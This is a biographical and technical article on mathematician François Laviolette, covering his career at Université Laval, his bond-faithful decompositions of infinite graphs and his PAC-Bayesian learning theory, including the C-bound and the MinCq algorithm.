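# François Laviolette (1962–2021): from graph theory to machine learning at Université Laval

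## Laviolette's training, career and the sources for them

François Laviolette (6 October 1962 – 26 December 2021) was a Quebec mathematician who became a leading researcher in machine learning theory. He first worked in graph theory, the mathematics of networks, and in his doctoral thesis he solved a problem about infinite graphs that had been open for about sixty years. In 2002 he joined Université Laval, in Quebec City, as a professor of computer science. There he worked on PAC-Bayesian theory, a branch of learning theory used to calculate limits on how often a learned rule will be wrong, and on applications in genomics, drug discovery and insurance. He also founded the university's big-data research centre, the Centre de recherche en données massives (CRDM), and directed it until he died of cancer at 59.

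People who worked with Laviolette remember him for different things. Do's (2022) obituary for the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), *In Memoriam*, put PAC-Bayesian theory first. Yoshua Bengio, then scientific director of the Montreal AI institute Mila, said in its *In Memoriam* that Laviolette had helped make AI and health one of Quebec's main areas of AI development. Christian Gagné, an engineering professor at Laval, told Université Laval that AI research there would not be what it is without him. *Dr. François Laviolette*, an award citation from the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association (CAIAC), ranks his work building the AI community above his science.

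### Education, teaching and the post at Laval

Laviolette took all three of his degrees in mathematics at Université de Montréal: a bachelor's in 1984, a master's in 1987 and a doctorate that CAIAC dates to 1997. His doctoral adviser was the graph theorist Gert Sabidussi. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Gert Sabidussi* lists thirteen doctorates that he supervised between 1966 and 2002. Two of those students, Pavol Hell and Jaroslav Nešetřil, also became prominent graph theorists.

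Laviolette received his doctorate ten years after his master's degree, probably partly because he was teaching. He taught for eleven years at Collège Jean-de-Brébeuf in Montreal before Laval hired him. If those years ran straight up to 2002, he started at the college around 1991, well before he finished his thesis. A computer-science bibliography lists six papers under the name *François Laviolette* by the end of 2002, starting with one on infinite graphs in 1994. All are on graphs and appeared in mathematics journals. The bibliography lists no machine-learning papers from before he took up his post in computer science and software engineering at 39.

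He was a full professor at Laval and director of the CRDM when he died. He also held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at Mila and an industrial research chair in machine learning for insurance, named for the insurer Intact and NSERC, the federal research council for science and engineering. He belonged to the scientific committee of Laval's Institute Intelligence and Data and had served as Quebec's head scientist on DEEL, a French and Canadian project on dependable AI.

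All of these roles are past, but some web pages still present them as current. The Institute Intelligence and Data's *François Laviolette* describes him in the present tense as professor and centre director. GRAIL, the machine learning research group at Laval, still lists him among its leaders, alongside Mario Marchand, with whom he did much of his work on learning theory.

### From graphs to classifiers

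In mathematics, a graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some pairs of them. The points might be people and the lines friendships, or the points stations and the lines track. *Decomposition of graphs*, a project description from the Danish university department DTU Compute, mentions neuroscience, optimisation and social networks among the fields that use graphs as models. Graph theorists mostly set applications aside and study what must be true of every graph with a given structure.

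For example, mathematicians have long known that someone can walk along every edge of a connected finite graph exactly once and return to the start if every vertex has an even number of edges, and not otherwise. The even number is necessary because each visit to a vertex uses one edge going in and one coming out. Proving that it is also sufficient takes a little more work, but the proof covers every finite graph, so nobody has to check them by trial and error. The argument fails for graphs with infinitely many vertices, since some vertices may have infinitely many edges, and an infinite number is neither even nor odd. Laviolette's thesis was about decompositions of infinite graphs, which are ways of splitting a graph's edges among simpler pieces.

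Machine learning is the study of programs that work out a rule from examples, so that a programmer doesn't have to write it by hand. The rule is often a classifier, which assigns a label to each new case. One of Laviolette's later projects used classifiers to predict whether bacteria would resist an antibiotic, by labelling each genome "resistant" or "not resistant".

What anyone wants to know about a classifier is its risk, the probability that it errs on a new example. If *h* is the classifier, *x* a case drawn at random from the population of interest and *y* the true label of *x*, then the risk is

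R(*h*) = Pr[*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*].

Nobody can compute the true risk directly, because that would take the whole population, labels included. A researcher has only a sample and a count of the errors on it. If they fix a classifier in advance and then test it on 1,000 fresh examples, a standard inequality guarantees that the test error rate has at least a 95% chance of falling within about 4.3 percentage points of the true risk.

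That guarantee fails in the most important case, when the program has chosen its rule *because* the rule does well on the examples at hand. A program that memorises its examples makes no errors on them but may do no better than a coin toss on the next case. Learning theory is largely the attempt to prove limits on risk that hold even when the rule is chosen this way. GRAIL says it is interested in how learning theory can offer strong guarantees on the accuracy of learned models.

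Laviolette's move from graph theory to machine learning seems a smaller change than it first looks, because a limit on risk is a theorem that has to be proved. The theorems concern probability instead of infinite structures, but a person who likes general statements with complete proofs can go on producing them.

The timing of Laviolette's shift to machine learning is easier to establish than the motive. CS-Can/Info-Can's *François Laviolette*, a posthumous award citation from Canada's computer science association, dates the start of the shift to his arrival in 2002. CAIAC says his interests "expanded" to include machine learning, and his publication record supports that description. His first three machine learning papers came out in 2005, the same year as a two-part work on decompositions of infinite graphs. Between 2003 and 2006 he also published on a third subject, the formal analysis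 of systems that behave partly at random. A 2006 paper used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, to tell whether two such systems behave alike. That looks like a bridge between computer science theory and machine learning, though nobody who knew him seems to have described it as one.

Laviolette also continued to work on graph theory. In 2007 he gave a talk at a workshop on infinite graphs in Banff, and his slides survive as *Tools to reduce infinite graph problems to its countable case* (Laviolette, 2007). He kept returning to cops and robbers, a pursuit game in which the players move along the edges of a graph. His earliest paper whose title refers to the game dates from 2000, and the last from August 2023, after his death. The last appeared in *Discrete Mathematics*, which had published his first paper 29 years earlier.

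Colleagues at Laval, too, first sought him out for his graph theory. Jacques Corbeil, a specialist in the genomics of infectious disease, recalled that in 2006 he and a student needed someone who knew graph theory to help them piece together DNA sequences, and discovered that Laviolette worked at the university. Laviolette had been there for four years by then.

No account in Laviolette's own words of why he moved from graph theory to machine learning has turned up. The tributes and award citations hardly quote him. Laval's tribute reproduces part of what he said at an event in his honour in late November 2021, a month before he died, but the passage is about data as a natural resource and doesn't mention his change of field. Any explanation, including the one above about theorems, is therefore inferred from what he published.

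### What the sources can establish

Most evidence about Laviolette's life comes from institutions that employed, funded or honoured him. They are reliable on his titles and posts, since they have direct knowledge of their own appointments. They are less reliable on earlier events, and least reliable on how much his work mattered, because obituaries and prize citations are not written to be critical.

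The pages from CIFAR, Mila and the Institute Intelligence and Data are also not fully independent of one another. All three institutions write that PAC-Bayesian theory gives insight into, or a better understanding of, machine learning algorithms, and they describe Laviolette's interest in interpretable AI in almost the same phrases about humans in the decision loop. Each probably adapted the same biography, written while he was alive, so their agreement may count as only one source.

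Colleagues' tributes include details that no official profile has, such as Corbeil's story of the search for a graph theorist. But these are memories that people shared within weeks of losing a friend.

Publication lists are free of grief and flattery and show when his interests appeared in print, but their counts and dates can mislead. The bibliography lists at least 109 items between 1994 and 2023, but it often counts the preliminary and final versions of a paper separately, so the number of distinct works is smaller. The *François Laviolette* page on the MaRDI portal, a mathematics database, dates one 2019 conference paper to March 2024 and his 1994 paper to January 1995. These appear to be indexing dates. Citation totals also need care. CS-Can/Info-Can reported more than 9,600 citations to his work, and CAIAC reported nearly 5,000 for one paper on domain adaptation (learning from one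 kind of data to predict on another). If the two counts are comparable, that paper accounts for about half of the total.

Several of the sources' disagreements are small. CAIAC says he founded the CRDM in 2015, whereas Laval's tribute gives 2016. CAIAC credits him with creating the scholarship fund that bears his name, while CS-Can/Info-Can credits his colleagues and friends. Laval's account explains both versions, since it says that close collaborators set up the fund and that he defined its aims shortly before he died. CS-Can/Info-Can also says the mathematician Paul Erdős posed the problem that Laviolette solved in his thesis, while IVADO's *François Laviolette*, a biographical note from a Montreal research consortium, lists Erdős only as one of the people who studied it.

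### The date of the doctorate

IVADO also dates the doctorate to 1995, two years earlier than CAIAC does. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of who supervised whom, also gives 1997. Université de Montréal's own record of the thesis would be the proper way to settle the date. Without it, the best check is a prize that Laviolette did not win.

In 1998 his thesis was one of seven finalists for the Distinguished Dissertation Award, run by the Council of Graduate Schools, an association of universities, and the thesis publisher University Microfilms International. Under the current rules, described in the council's *CGS ProQuest Distinguished Dissertation*, a committee of deans from member universities picks the winners, and the eligible fields alternate from year to year. Mathematics was eligible in 2018, 2022 and 2026. If the same alternation held in the 1990s, it was also eligible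 in 1998.

The Council of Graduate Schools' *2022 CGS/ProQuest Distinguished Dissertation Awards* (2022) requires nominees to have received the degree, or completed all its requirements, between 1 July 2020 and 30 June 2022. The notice that Northeastern University posted for the 2018 competition also gives a two-year window, from July 2016 to June 2018. If the same rule applied in 1998, the window would have opened on 1 July 1996, so a doctorate from 1997 would fall inside it and one from 1995 would miss it by at least six months.

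This isn't proof, because the Council may have had other rules in 1998, but it supports the two sources that give 1997. The next sentence of IVADO's note, however, is carelessly written and has "an old problem 60" for the sixty-year-old problem. The year 1995 could be a slip or the year he finished a draft. 1997 is much more likely to be the year of the degree.

In 2022 each university could nominate only one dissertation across mathematics, the physical sciences and engineering. If that limit already applied when Laviolette's thesis was nominated, Université de Montréal had chosen it over all its other dissertations in those fields.

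### Students and posthumous honours

The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *François Laviolette* lists ten people who completed doctorates under him, all at Laval. They are Sami Zhioua (2008), Alexandre Lacasse (2010), Sara Shanian (2012), Sébastien Boisvert (2014), Pascal Germain (2015), Alexandre Lacoste (2015), Jean-Francis Roy (2018), Alexandre Drouin (2019), Ulysse Côté-Allard (2020) and Maxime Deraspe (2021). Germain has since supervised a doctorate himself.

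The Mathematics Genealogy Project's count of ten students is probably a minimum, because the project relies on people sending in names and records only doctorates. Corbeil said that he and Laviolette had jointly supervised 18 student researchers, who may well include master's students. The two counts overlap by at least one student, Sébastien Boisvert, whose page on the project's site lists Corbeil as his second adviser.

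CAIAC gave Laviolette its Lifetime Achievement Award for 2022, and CS-Can/Info-Can also honoured him after his death. IVADO's *In memoriam* (2022) counts the scholarship fund as part of his legacy. The fund supports student researchers at Laval who share his view that society should treat data as a natural resource.

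## Proofs about infinite graphs

Laviolette's two main papers on graphs came out in 2005, eight years after his doctorate. In the first, he showed how to break any graph into countable pieces in a way that preserves how its parts connect. A countable set is either finite or can be listed one by one, like the whole numbers. In the second, he used those pieces to determine which graphs can be split into circuits.

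### Cuts, bonds and circuits

A cut in a graph is the set of edges that run between two groups into which the vertices have been divided. A bond is a cut that contains no smaller cut. In a connected graph, a cut is a bond exactly when each group is still connected after the cut's edges are removed, and every cut is made up of bonds that share no edges. Bonds measure how strongly two vertices are connected. By Menger's theorem, the largest number of paths between two vertices that share no edges equals the size of the smallest bond that separates them.

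A cycle is a path that returns to its start. A ray is a path that starts at one vertex and goes on forever, and a double ray goes on forever in both directions. Laviolette counted cycles and double rays as circuits, since each is connected and has exactly two edges at every vertex.

Crispin Nash-Williams proved in 1960 that a graph's edges can be split into finite cycles exactly when no finite cut has an odd number of edges. The condition is necessary because a cycle that crosses a cut must cross back, so each cycle uses an even number of the cut's edges. An even number of edges at every vertex is not enough. Bowler and Joó (2024) give the double ray as a counterexample in *Circuit-partition of infinite matroids*. Each of its vertices has two edges, but it contains no cycle, and each edge alone forms an odd cut.

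In *Nash-Williams' cycle-decomposition theorem*, Thomassen (2016) calls the other direction "remarkably difficult" for uncountable graphs but an easy exercise for countable ones. Laviolette set out the countable argument in his 2007 slides from Banff. He lists the edges as *e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃, .... An edge on no cycle would be a one-edge cut, so in a graph without odd cuts every edge lies on a cycle. He removes a cycle through *e*₁. This cycle uses an even number of edges from every finite cut, so the remaining graph still has no odd cut. He then removes a cycle through the first edge left on the list, and repeats. Every edge has a finite place on the list, so it eventually belongs to one of the removed cycles.

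With uncountably many edges, no such list exists, and some edges have to wait until infinitely many cycles have been removed, by which time the method may have failed. For example, suppose infinitely many separate paths run between two vertices. If the procedure pairs off all but one of them into cycles, an infinite cut shrinks to a single edge, so the remaining path lies on no cycle.

### Countable pieces that keep the bonds

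Laviolette's way round this was to cut the graph into countable pieces first and then run the easy argument inside each piece. That works only if the cutting creates no new odd cuts. He called a decomposition into connected, countable pieces bond-faithful if it meets two conditions:

1. every countable bond of the whole graph lies entirely inside one piece;
2. every finite bond of a piece is also a bond of the whole graph.

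In *Decompositions of infinite graphs* (2005), Laviolette proved that every graph has such a decomposition, in which the finite bonds of the pieces are exactly those of the graph.

For example, a graph may consist of uncountably many triangles that share one vertex and nothing else. Both sides of a bond must be connected, so the side without the shared vertex consists of one or both of the outer vertices of a single triangle. Either way, the bond is two edges of that triangle, and those pairs are also the bonds of the triangle on its own. Taking each triangle as a piece therefore preserves every bond. If a single edge were a piece, it would have a bond of one edge, which the whole graph does not have, and someone who studied only the pieces would wrongly conclude that the graph has an odd cut.

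Laviolette also proved a version that preserves bonds up to any chosen infinite size, with correspondingly larger pieces. His proof assumed the Generalized Continuum Hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that cannot be proved or refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics. The version with countable pieces did not need this assumption, and Soukup (2010) proved the more general version without it in *Elementary submodels in infinite combinatorics*.

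### How the proof goes

The Banff slides sketch the proof in six steps. The first three deal with false bonds, meaning bonds of a piece that are not bonds of the whole graph.

Laviolette first showed that any graph without a bridge (an edge that is a cut by itself) splits into countable pieces without bridges. He then took any decomposition into countable pieces and merged some of them into larger countable pieces, so that no false bond of an old piece remained a bond of the new one. Merging can create new false bonds, so he repeated this step indefinitely. A finite false bond in the final pieces would already have been present at some stage, and the next merger would have destroyed it. Merging also never breaks up a bond that already lies inside one piece, so he only needed to find a countable decomposition that meets condition 1, and this procedure would then secure condition 2.

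The other three steps produce that decomposition. The fourth is a theorem that if a vertex has uncountably many edges, either removing it disconnects the graph or uncountably many paths that meet only at their ends join it to some other vertex. In the fifth step Laviolette glued together all vertices that have uncountably many edge-disjoint paths between them. This loses no countable bond, since by Menger's theorem none could have separated those vertices. He then cut the glued graph into its blocks, the largest parts that stay connected when any one vertex is removed. By the fourth step no vertex can have uncountably many edges within a block, so each block is countable, and the blocks form a bond-faithful decomposition of the glued graph. The sixth step is to undo the gluing and carry the decomposition back to the original graph. Laviolette labelled it "the hard step", and the slides don't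 explain how he did it.

The triangles illustrate the easy part of this. No two of their vertices have uncountably many paths between them, so there is nothing to glue. Removing the shared vertex disconnects the graph, and the blocks are the triangles.

### Which graphs split into circuits

Laviolette wrote in the abstract of the 2005 paper that his main reason for introducing these decompositions was "a complete solution of the circuit decomposition problem". Nash-Williams had settled the question for finite cycles. More graphs can be decomposed if double rays are also allowed as pieces, so a different test is needed to determine which ones.

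A double ray is itself a circuit, so it splits into circuits. Each of its edges is an odd cut, of size one, with a ray on each side. A ray with a starting vertex does not split into circuits, because that vertex has only one edge and no circuit can pass through it. Each edge is again an odd cut, but one side is finite and so contains no ray.

The same reasoning gives a necessary condition for splitting any graph's edges into circuits. In such a decomposition, at least one circuit crosses each odd cut an odd number of times. A cycle crosses every cut an even number of times, so this circuit must be a double ray with one end on each side. Both sides of every odd cut must therefore contain rays. Laviolette called this the easy theorem and gave a counterexample to its converse.

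Removing some rays creates a new odd bond. Suppose a vertex *u* has an edge to every even-numbered vertex of a ray, a vertex *v* has an edge to every odd-numbered one, and one further edge joins *u* to *v*. Infinitely many edge-disjoint paths then connect *u* and *v* through short stretches of the ray. After the ray is removed, only the edge between *u* and *v* connects them, and that edge is an odd bond. Graph theorists say that *u* and *v* dominate the ray because each has infinitely many separate paths to it.

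This difficulty disappears if nothing dominates the rays. Laviolette proved that a graph splits into undominated circuits exactly when both sides of every odd cut contain undominated rays. For countable graphs he could reuse the list argument almost unchanged, and for uncountable ones he applied the bond-faithful theorem. But some dominated rays are harmless, so this was not the full answer. His main theorem is that a graph splits into circuits exactly when both sides of every odd cut contain *eligible* rays. Roughly, a ray is eligible if removing it creates no odd bond between vertices that dominated it and no new vertices of odd type. The slides give only this essential idea, not a full definition. According to the slides, any graph that fails this condition has an odd cut with one side that is basically one of four graphs.

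### Was it a problem of Erdős?

None of the tributes to Laviolette states the sixty-year-old problem that his thesis solved. CS-Can/Info-Can comes closest, saying that the problem concerned the decomposition of infinite graphs. It also says that Erdős posed the problem, while IVADO says only that he studied it and CAIAC does not mention him.

The circuit problem is the obvious candidate. Laviolette's first paper, from 1994, was already about decomposing infinite graphs of this kind, and he described the 2005 solution as complete. A table on one of his Banff slides lists ways to extend Euler's theorem from finite graphs to infinite ones. He credited one row to a 1938 paper by Erdős and two co-authors and another to Nash-Williams, and put question marks next to decomposition into circuits.

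Erdős, Grünwald and Vázsonyi (1938) addressed a different question in *Über Euler-Linien unendlicher Graphen*. They asked when an infinite graph has an Euler line, meaning a single route that is infinite in both directions and uses every edge exactly once. Unlike a circuit, an Euler line may pass through the same vertex many times. They credited the question to the Hungarian graph theorist Dénes König and answered it. The graph must be connected, with countably many edges and no vertex of odd degree. Deleting any finite part must leave at most two infinite components, and deleting a finite part in which every degree is even must leave exactly one.

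Erdős and Gallai confirm the origin in *Bemerkungen über König's Einfluß auf Arbeiten über unendliche Graphen*, recalling that they and Vázsonyi found the result in 1936 at König's direct suggestion. Gallai appears in the 1938 paper under his earlier name, Grünwald. Saunders Mac Lane's review of the paper by Erdős and colleagues lists several applications, and the closest to Laviolette's subject is a set of conditions for covering a graph with a finite number of lines. The review doesn't mention a circuit problem.

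The dates fit, since sixty years before a 1997 doctorate is 1937, which falls between the years of discovery and publication. Later graph theorists also used the paper as a starting point for work on decomposition. *Infinite Euler graphs* opens with the earlier paper's result and then extends Veblen's theorem, which is about splitting finite graphs into cycles.

Laviolette's sixty-year-old problem was very probably the circuit problem, and the sixty years probably run from the work of Erdős and his co-authors, though both points are inferences. There is much less support for the claim that Erdős *posed* the problem, since the question he and his co-authors solved in their 1938 paper was König's. Erdős posed a great many problems and may have raised the circuit problem elsewhere, but IVADO's weaker wording fits the evidence better.

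### What others did with the theorem

Laviolette's original proof relied on Nash-Williams's theorem, so nobody could use his result to explain why that theorem was true. Thomassen removed this dependence. He first proved that in any graph without bridges one can choose cycles so that every edge lies on at least one of them and on at most countably many. Each chosen cycle then shares edges with only countably many others. Thomassen grouped cycles that share edges, directly or through a chain of other cycles, into countable pieces without bridges. He then merged these pieces repeatedly to destroy the false bonds, much as Laviolette had done.

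Nash-Williams's theorem now follows in a few lines. If a graph has no odd cut, neither do its bond-faithful pieces, and the list argument splits each piece into cycles. Thomassen did all this without infinite cardinals or transfinite induction. He also lowered the bound on the number of cycles per edge from countably many to seven. In the abstract of a 2015 talk, *From finite to infinite graphs*, he noted that lowering it to two would prove the strong form of the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known open problem in graph theory.

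The most important application so far is to a problem like making every street in a town one-way while keeping as many routes as possible between any two places. Write λ(*x*, *y*) for the largest number of edge-disjoint paths between *x* and *y*. Nash-Williams proved in 1960 that every finite graph has an orientation in which every pair of vertices *x* and *y* has at least ⌊λ(*x*, *y*)/2⌋ edge-disjoint directed paths from *x* to *y* (the brackets mean rounding down). He claimed the same for infinite graphs but later retracted the claim, and it became known as the strong orientation conjecture.

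Pitz and Stegemann (2024), in *The strong Nash-Williams orientation theorem for rayless graphs*, used Laviolette's theorem to show that it is enough to prove the conjecture for countable graphs. They split the graph into bond-faithful pieces, oriented each piece well and put the pieces back together. When λ(*x*, *y*) is finite, this works because there is a path from *x* to *y* that runs through each piece in at most one stretch. If the two ends of a stretch had fewer than λ(*x*, *y*) edge-disjoint paths between them in their piece, a bond of the piece with fewer than λ(*x*, *y*) edges would separate them. That bond would also be a bond of the whole graph and, since the path never comes back to the piece, would separate *x* from *y*, which no bond that small can do. Each piece therefore has enough directed paths, and they link up from one piece to the next. Pitz and Stegemann then proved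 the conjecture for all graphs that contain no rays.

Assem, Mahmoud and Miraftab (November 2026) proved the strong conjecture for all graphs in their paper *Nash-Williams' orientation theorems for infinite graphs*. Their new work is all on countable graphs, and they extended the result to uncountable graphs through Pitz and Stegemann's reduction, so their proof depends on Laviolette's theorem. The weak conjecture is only that a graph in which every cut has at least 2*k* edges has an orientation with *k* edge-disjoint directed paths from any vertex to any other. It follows from the strong conjecture, but they also proved it separately without using bond-faithful decompositions.

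Other mathematicians have extended the theorem beyond ordinary graphs. Bowler and Joó include what they call "a Laviolette theorem" for finitary matroids, structures that generalise both the cycles of a graph and linear dependence among vectors. *Disjoint dijoins for classes of dicuts in finite and infinite digraphs* (2021) applies the theorem to graphs whose edges have directions, and *Kriesell's conjecture for infinite graphs* (2026) also uses bond-faithful pieces. In 1997, Laviolette, Hahn and Širáň introduced edge-ends, which group together rays that no finite set of edges can separate. *Edge-connectivity between (edge-)ends of infinite graphs* (2024) uses their definition to state a version of Menger's theorem for edge-ends.

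### Cops, robbers and later graph papers

After 2005 Laviolette published mostly on machine learning, and his later graph papers were largely about the game of cops and robbers. The two players take turns, and a graph is cop-win if the cop can always catch the robber. A finite path is cop-win because the robber eventually reaches the end, but a cycle of four vertices is not, because the robber can always stay opposite the cop. Infinite graphs complicate this subject too, since on a ray the robber can run away forever. Laviolette's 2000 paper covered both infinite graphs and "weakly cop-win" ones.

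The game also appears in his later, more applied work. A 2015 conference paper used it to bound the optimal path in a search problem like the one a rescue team faces when looking for a moving target, and a 2021 paper added randomness to the rules. His posthumous 2023 paper, "A cop-winning strategy on strongly cop-win graphs", is again about how the cop wins.

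## Learning theory with Mario Marchand and its tests

Mario Marchand, Laviolette's main collaborator in learning theory and co-leader of the GRAIL research group, worked in the same department. Several of the doctoral students already listed, including Pascal Germain and Alexandre Lacasse, co-wrote the group's main papers. Laviolette's share of this work is hard to separate from the others'. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2015), the group's long paper on majority votes, states that all five authors contributed equally.

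In 2002, the year Laviolette arrived, Marchand and John Shawe-Taylor published the set covering machine, a program that builds its classifier from a small part of the training data. Laviolette and Marchand (2005) then proved limits on the risk of such classifiers in *PAC-Bayes Risk Bounds for Sample-Compressed Gibbs Classifiers*. Laviolette seems to have entered machine learning through a problem Marchand was already working on.

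Laviolette's 2006 paper on reinforcement learning, written with his colleague Josée Desharnais and their student Sami Zhioua, is less likely to have led him into machine learning, because it came out a year after his first work with Marchand.

### What a PAC-Bayesian bound promises

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". David McAllester, who started this line of work in the late 1990s, wanted guarantees for programs that spread weight over many classifiers. The researcher chooses a set of weights *P*, the prior, before seeing any data, and training produces a new set *Q*, the posterior. The guarantee concerns the Gibbs classifier, which picks one classifier at random according to *Q* for each new case and returns that classifier's answer.

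Write *r* for the true risk of the Gibbs classifier and *r*ₛ for its error rate on *m* training examples. In one version of the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ,

*r* ≤ *r*ₛ + √( [KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(2√*m*/δ)] / 2*m* ).

KL(*Q*‖*P*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the weights. The inequality holds for every *Q* at once, including one chosen because it does well on the training data.

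For example, suppose there are 1,000 classifiers with equal prior weights, 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.05. If the program puts all its weight on one classifier, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and the true risk exceeds the training error by at most 8.4 percentage points. If it spreads its weight evenly over half of them, the divergence is only ln 2 and the limit falls to 6.3 points. Both limits are higher than the 4.3 points for a classifier fixed in advance because the program chooses its weights after seeing the training examples.

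By 2010 several versions of this theorem existed, and the Laval group had proved a general one that covers the best known. Laviolette (2010) introduced it as "a PAC-Bayes bound to rule them all" in *La théorie PAC-Bayes en apprentissage supervisé*, a talk he gave near Paris, and credited the line, roughly, to Tolkien. The short proof takes any convex measure of the distance between training error and true risk, multiplies it by *m*, and averages its exponential over the prior. Markov's inequality bounds that average with high probability. Switching from the prior's weights to the posterior's adds the divergence term, and convexity then gives a bound on the distance between the posterior's average training error and its average true risk. Different distance measures give the different published bounds.

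In the same talk he minimised one of these bounds over linear classifiers and arrived at almost the same formula as the support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. One of the resulting programs made fewer test errors than the SVM on ten of the 19 data sets he showed, more on five and the same number on four.

The prior must be chosen before anyone sees the data, but many programs, including the SVM, build their classifiers from training examples. In work published in 2005 and 2007, Laviolette and Marchand extended the theory to such classifiers by putting the prior on descriptions instead. A description is a list of positions in the training set ("examples 3, 17 and 40") plus a message containing any other information needed. It can be written down in advance, and it becomes a classifier once the data arrive. They counted errors only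 on examples outside the listed subset, and in the bound they replaced *m* with *m* minus the average size of the subset. Their 2007 paper, *PAC-Bayes Risk Bounds for Stochastic Averages and Majority Votes of Sample-Compressed Classifiers*, also covered classifiers that may abstain. In *A PAC-Bayes Sample Compression Approach to Kernel Methods* (2011), Germain, Lacoste and colleagues showed that an SVM is itself a majority vote of classifiers that each need at most one training example.

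### The C-bound

Hardly anyone uses a Gibbs classifier in practice. People take a weighted majority vote of the classifiers instead. When the vote is wrong on a case, classifiers with at least half the weight are wrong on it, so the vote's risk is at most 2*r*. This bound is loose when the classifiers are individually weak, because classifiers that are each wrong 40% of the time can still produce a good vote if they are wrong on different cases.

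The C-bound takes this into account by using the voters' disagreement *d*, the probability that two voters drawn at random give different answers on a random example. Suppose voters with a share *w* of the total weight are wrong on an example. The vote's margin is *M* = 1 − 2*w*, the correct voters' share minus the incorrect voters' share, and the vote is wrong when *M* is zero or negative (ties count as errors). The average of *w* over all examples is *r*, so the mean of *M* is 1 − 2*r*. Two random voters disagree on the example with probability 2*w*(1 − *w*), and *M*² = 1 − 4*w*(1 − *w*), so the mean of *M*² is 1 − 2*d*. The variance of *M* is therefore (1 − 2*d*) − (1 − 2*r*)².

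By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, a quantity with positive mean μ and variance σ² is zero or less with probability at most σ²/(σ² + μ²). Here the denominator is simply 1 − 2*d*. So if *r* is below 1/2,

risk of the majority vote ≤ 1 − (1 − 2*r*)² / (1 − 2*d*).

With *r* = 0.4, the older bound is 0.8 for any *d*. The C-bound is also 0.8 at *d* = 0.40, but it falls to 0.6 at *d* = 0.45 and to 0.33 at *d* = 0.47. It reaches zero at *d* = 0.48, the largest disagreement possible for this *r*. In that case, voters with exactly 40% of the weight are wrong on every example, so the majority is always right. The C-bound is worse than the older one when *d* is less than *r*. For instance, if all the voters are identical, *d* is 0 and the C-bound is 0.96, although the vote's true risk is 0.4.

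Germain and colleagues also proved that when *d* is at least *r*, the C-bound is the tightest bound obtainable from the mean and variance of the margin alone. For *n* equally weighted voters who err independently, the bound is at most 1/[*n*(1 − 2*r*)²], so with *r* = 0.4 a thousand of them would have a risk of at most 2.5%. Real voters learn from the same data and are rarely independent. The C-bound also has a more practical advantage, because researchers can estimate the disagreement *d* from unlabelled examples, which are usually easy to collect.

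The Laval group published the inequality in 2006, but in *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms*, Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) credit it to Leo Breiman's earlier work on random forests. Laviolette and his colleagues added PAC-Bayesian guarantees, which limit the true value of the C-bound using only training data, and a learning algorithm based on the C-bound.

### Tests against AdaBoost and support vector machines

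Most of the tests in the 2015 paper involve AdaBoost, an algorithm that adds weak voters one at a time, giving more weight to the examples that earlier voters got wrong. The voters are decision stumps, which compare one attribute with a threshold.

Germain and colleagues first ran AdaBoost for 100 rounds on several standard data sets and took measurements every five rounds. The C-bound was almost linearly related to the vote's error rate, while the Gibbs risk, the disagreement and the variance of the margin each showed no clear relation to it. This is good evidence that the formula combines the right quantities, but it doesn't show that the C-bound can predict the error rate on unseen examples, because they computed both on the same test examples.

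The second experiment used the C-bound to decide when to stop AdaBoost, which can overfit if it runs for too long. On 17 data sets, with at most 400 training examples each, the group ran AdaBoost for 1,000 rounds and kept the vote with the lowest C-bound on the training data. The table shows the number of data sets on which this rule led to fewer or more test errors than each of four alternatives.

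| Alternative rule | C-bound better | Tied | C-bound worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest training error | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Lowest error on a reserved 10% of the data | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Run all 1,000 rounds | 12 | 3 | 2 |

Cross-validation, which trains repeatedly on part of the data and tests on the rest, did about as well as the C-bound but takes longer. The advantage over the reserved 10% is suggestive but not statistically significant.

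The group's algorithm, MinCq, chooses the voters' weights to minimise the C-bound. Their first attempts to do this directly overfitted the training data, and the mean margin and the mean squared margin both drifted towards zero, which made the formula unstable. So they fixed the mean margin at a small positive value and minimised the mean squared margin, which amounts to maximising disagreement at a given average accuracy. They also paired each voter with its opposite and capped every weight, which limits overfitting without ruling out any majority vote. Ordinary optimisation software can solve the resulting problem.

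MinCq did best on handwritten digits. The group divided a well-known collection into 45 two-way tasks with 500 training examples each, and MinCq beat both the SVM and AdaBoost by statistically significant margins. On 31 varied data sets from a public repository, the results were close to even. MinCq made fewer errors than the SVM on 16, more on 13 and the same number on two. Compared with AdaBoost, it made fewer errors on 14, more on 12 and the same number on five. On four sets of Amazon reviews, which had to be classified as favourable or unfavourable, MinCq beat the SVM on three, by at most 0.2 percentage points, and tied on the fourth. MinCq was therefore competitive, but on most problems users of the SVM or AdaBoost had little reason to switch.

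The theory had given the group a good quantity to minimise, but not useful guarantees. In all these comparisons, the guaranteed upper bounds on the vote's risk were too close to 1 to be useful, because the voters were weak and cross-validation always picked a mean margin close to zero, where the bounds are loosest. With stronger voters (100 decision trees on a mushroom data set), the best bounds fell below 0.2, while the vote's actual error rate was under 0.001. Even these bounds were too loose for choosing the algorithm's settings, so the group went on using cross-validation.

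### Guarantees since 2015

MinCq minimises the C-bound's value on the training data. Viallard and colleagues, who included Germain but not Laviolette, instead minimised the guaranteed limit itself, in three versions. Averaged over 16 data sets, with decision trees as voters, their best program had a test error of 5.9% and a guaranteed limit of 37.8%, compared with 7.8% and 92.5% for MinCq. MinCq is slow on large data sets, so they trained it on only 400 examples for seven of the 16, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to it.

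Another program in the same test minimised only the older bound, twice the Gibbs risk. It had the lowest limit, 31.3%, and the highest error, 8.3%. This supports the idea behind the C-bound, since ignoring disagreement gave a lower limit but a worse classifier. A method by Masegosa and colleagues accounts for disagreement differently, by limiting the vote's risk to four times the probability that two random voters are both wrong. It matched the best program's error, with a limit of 39.3%. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents this type of bound and cites the Laval group's 2015 paper for one step of the proof.

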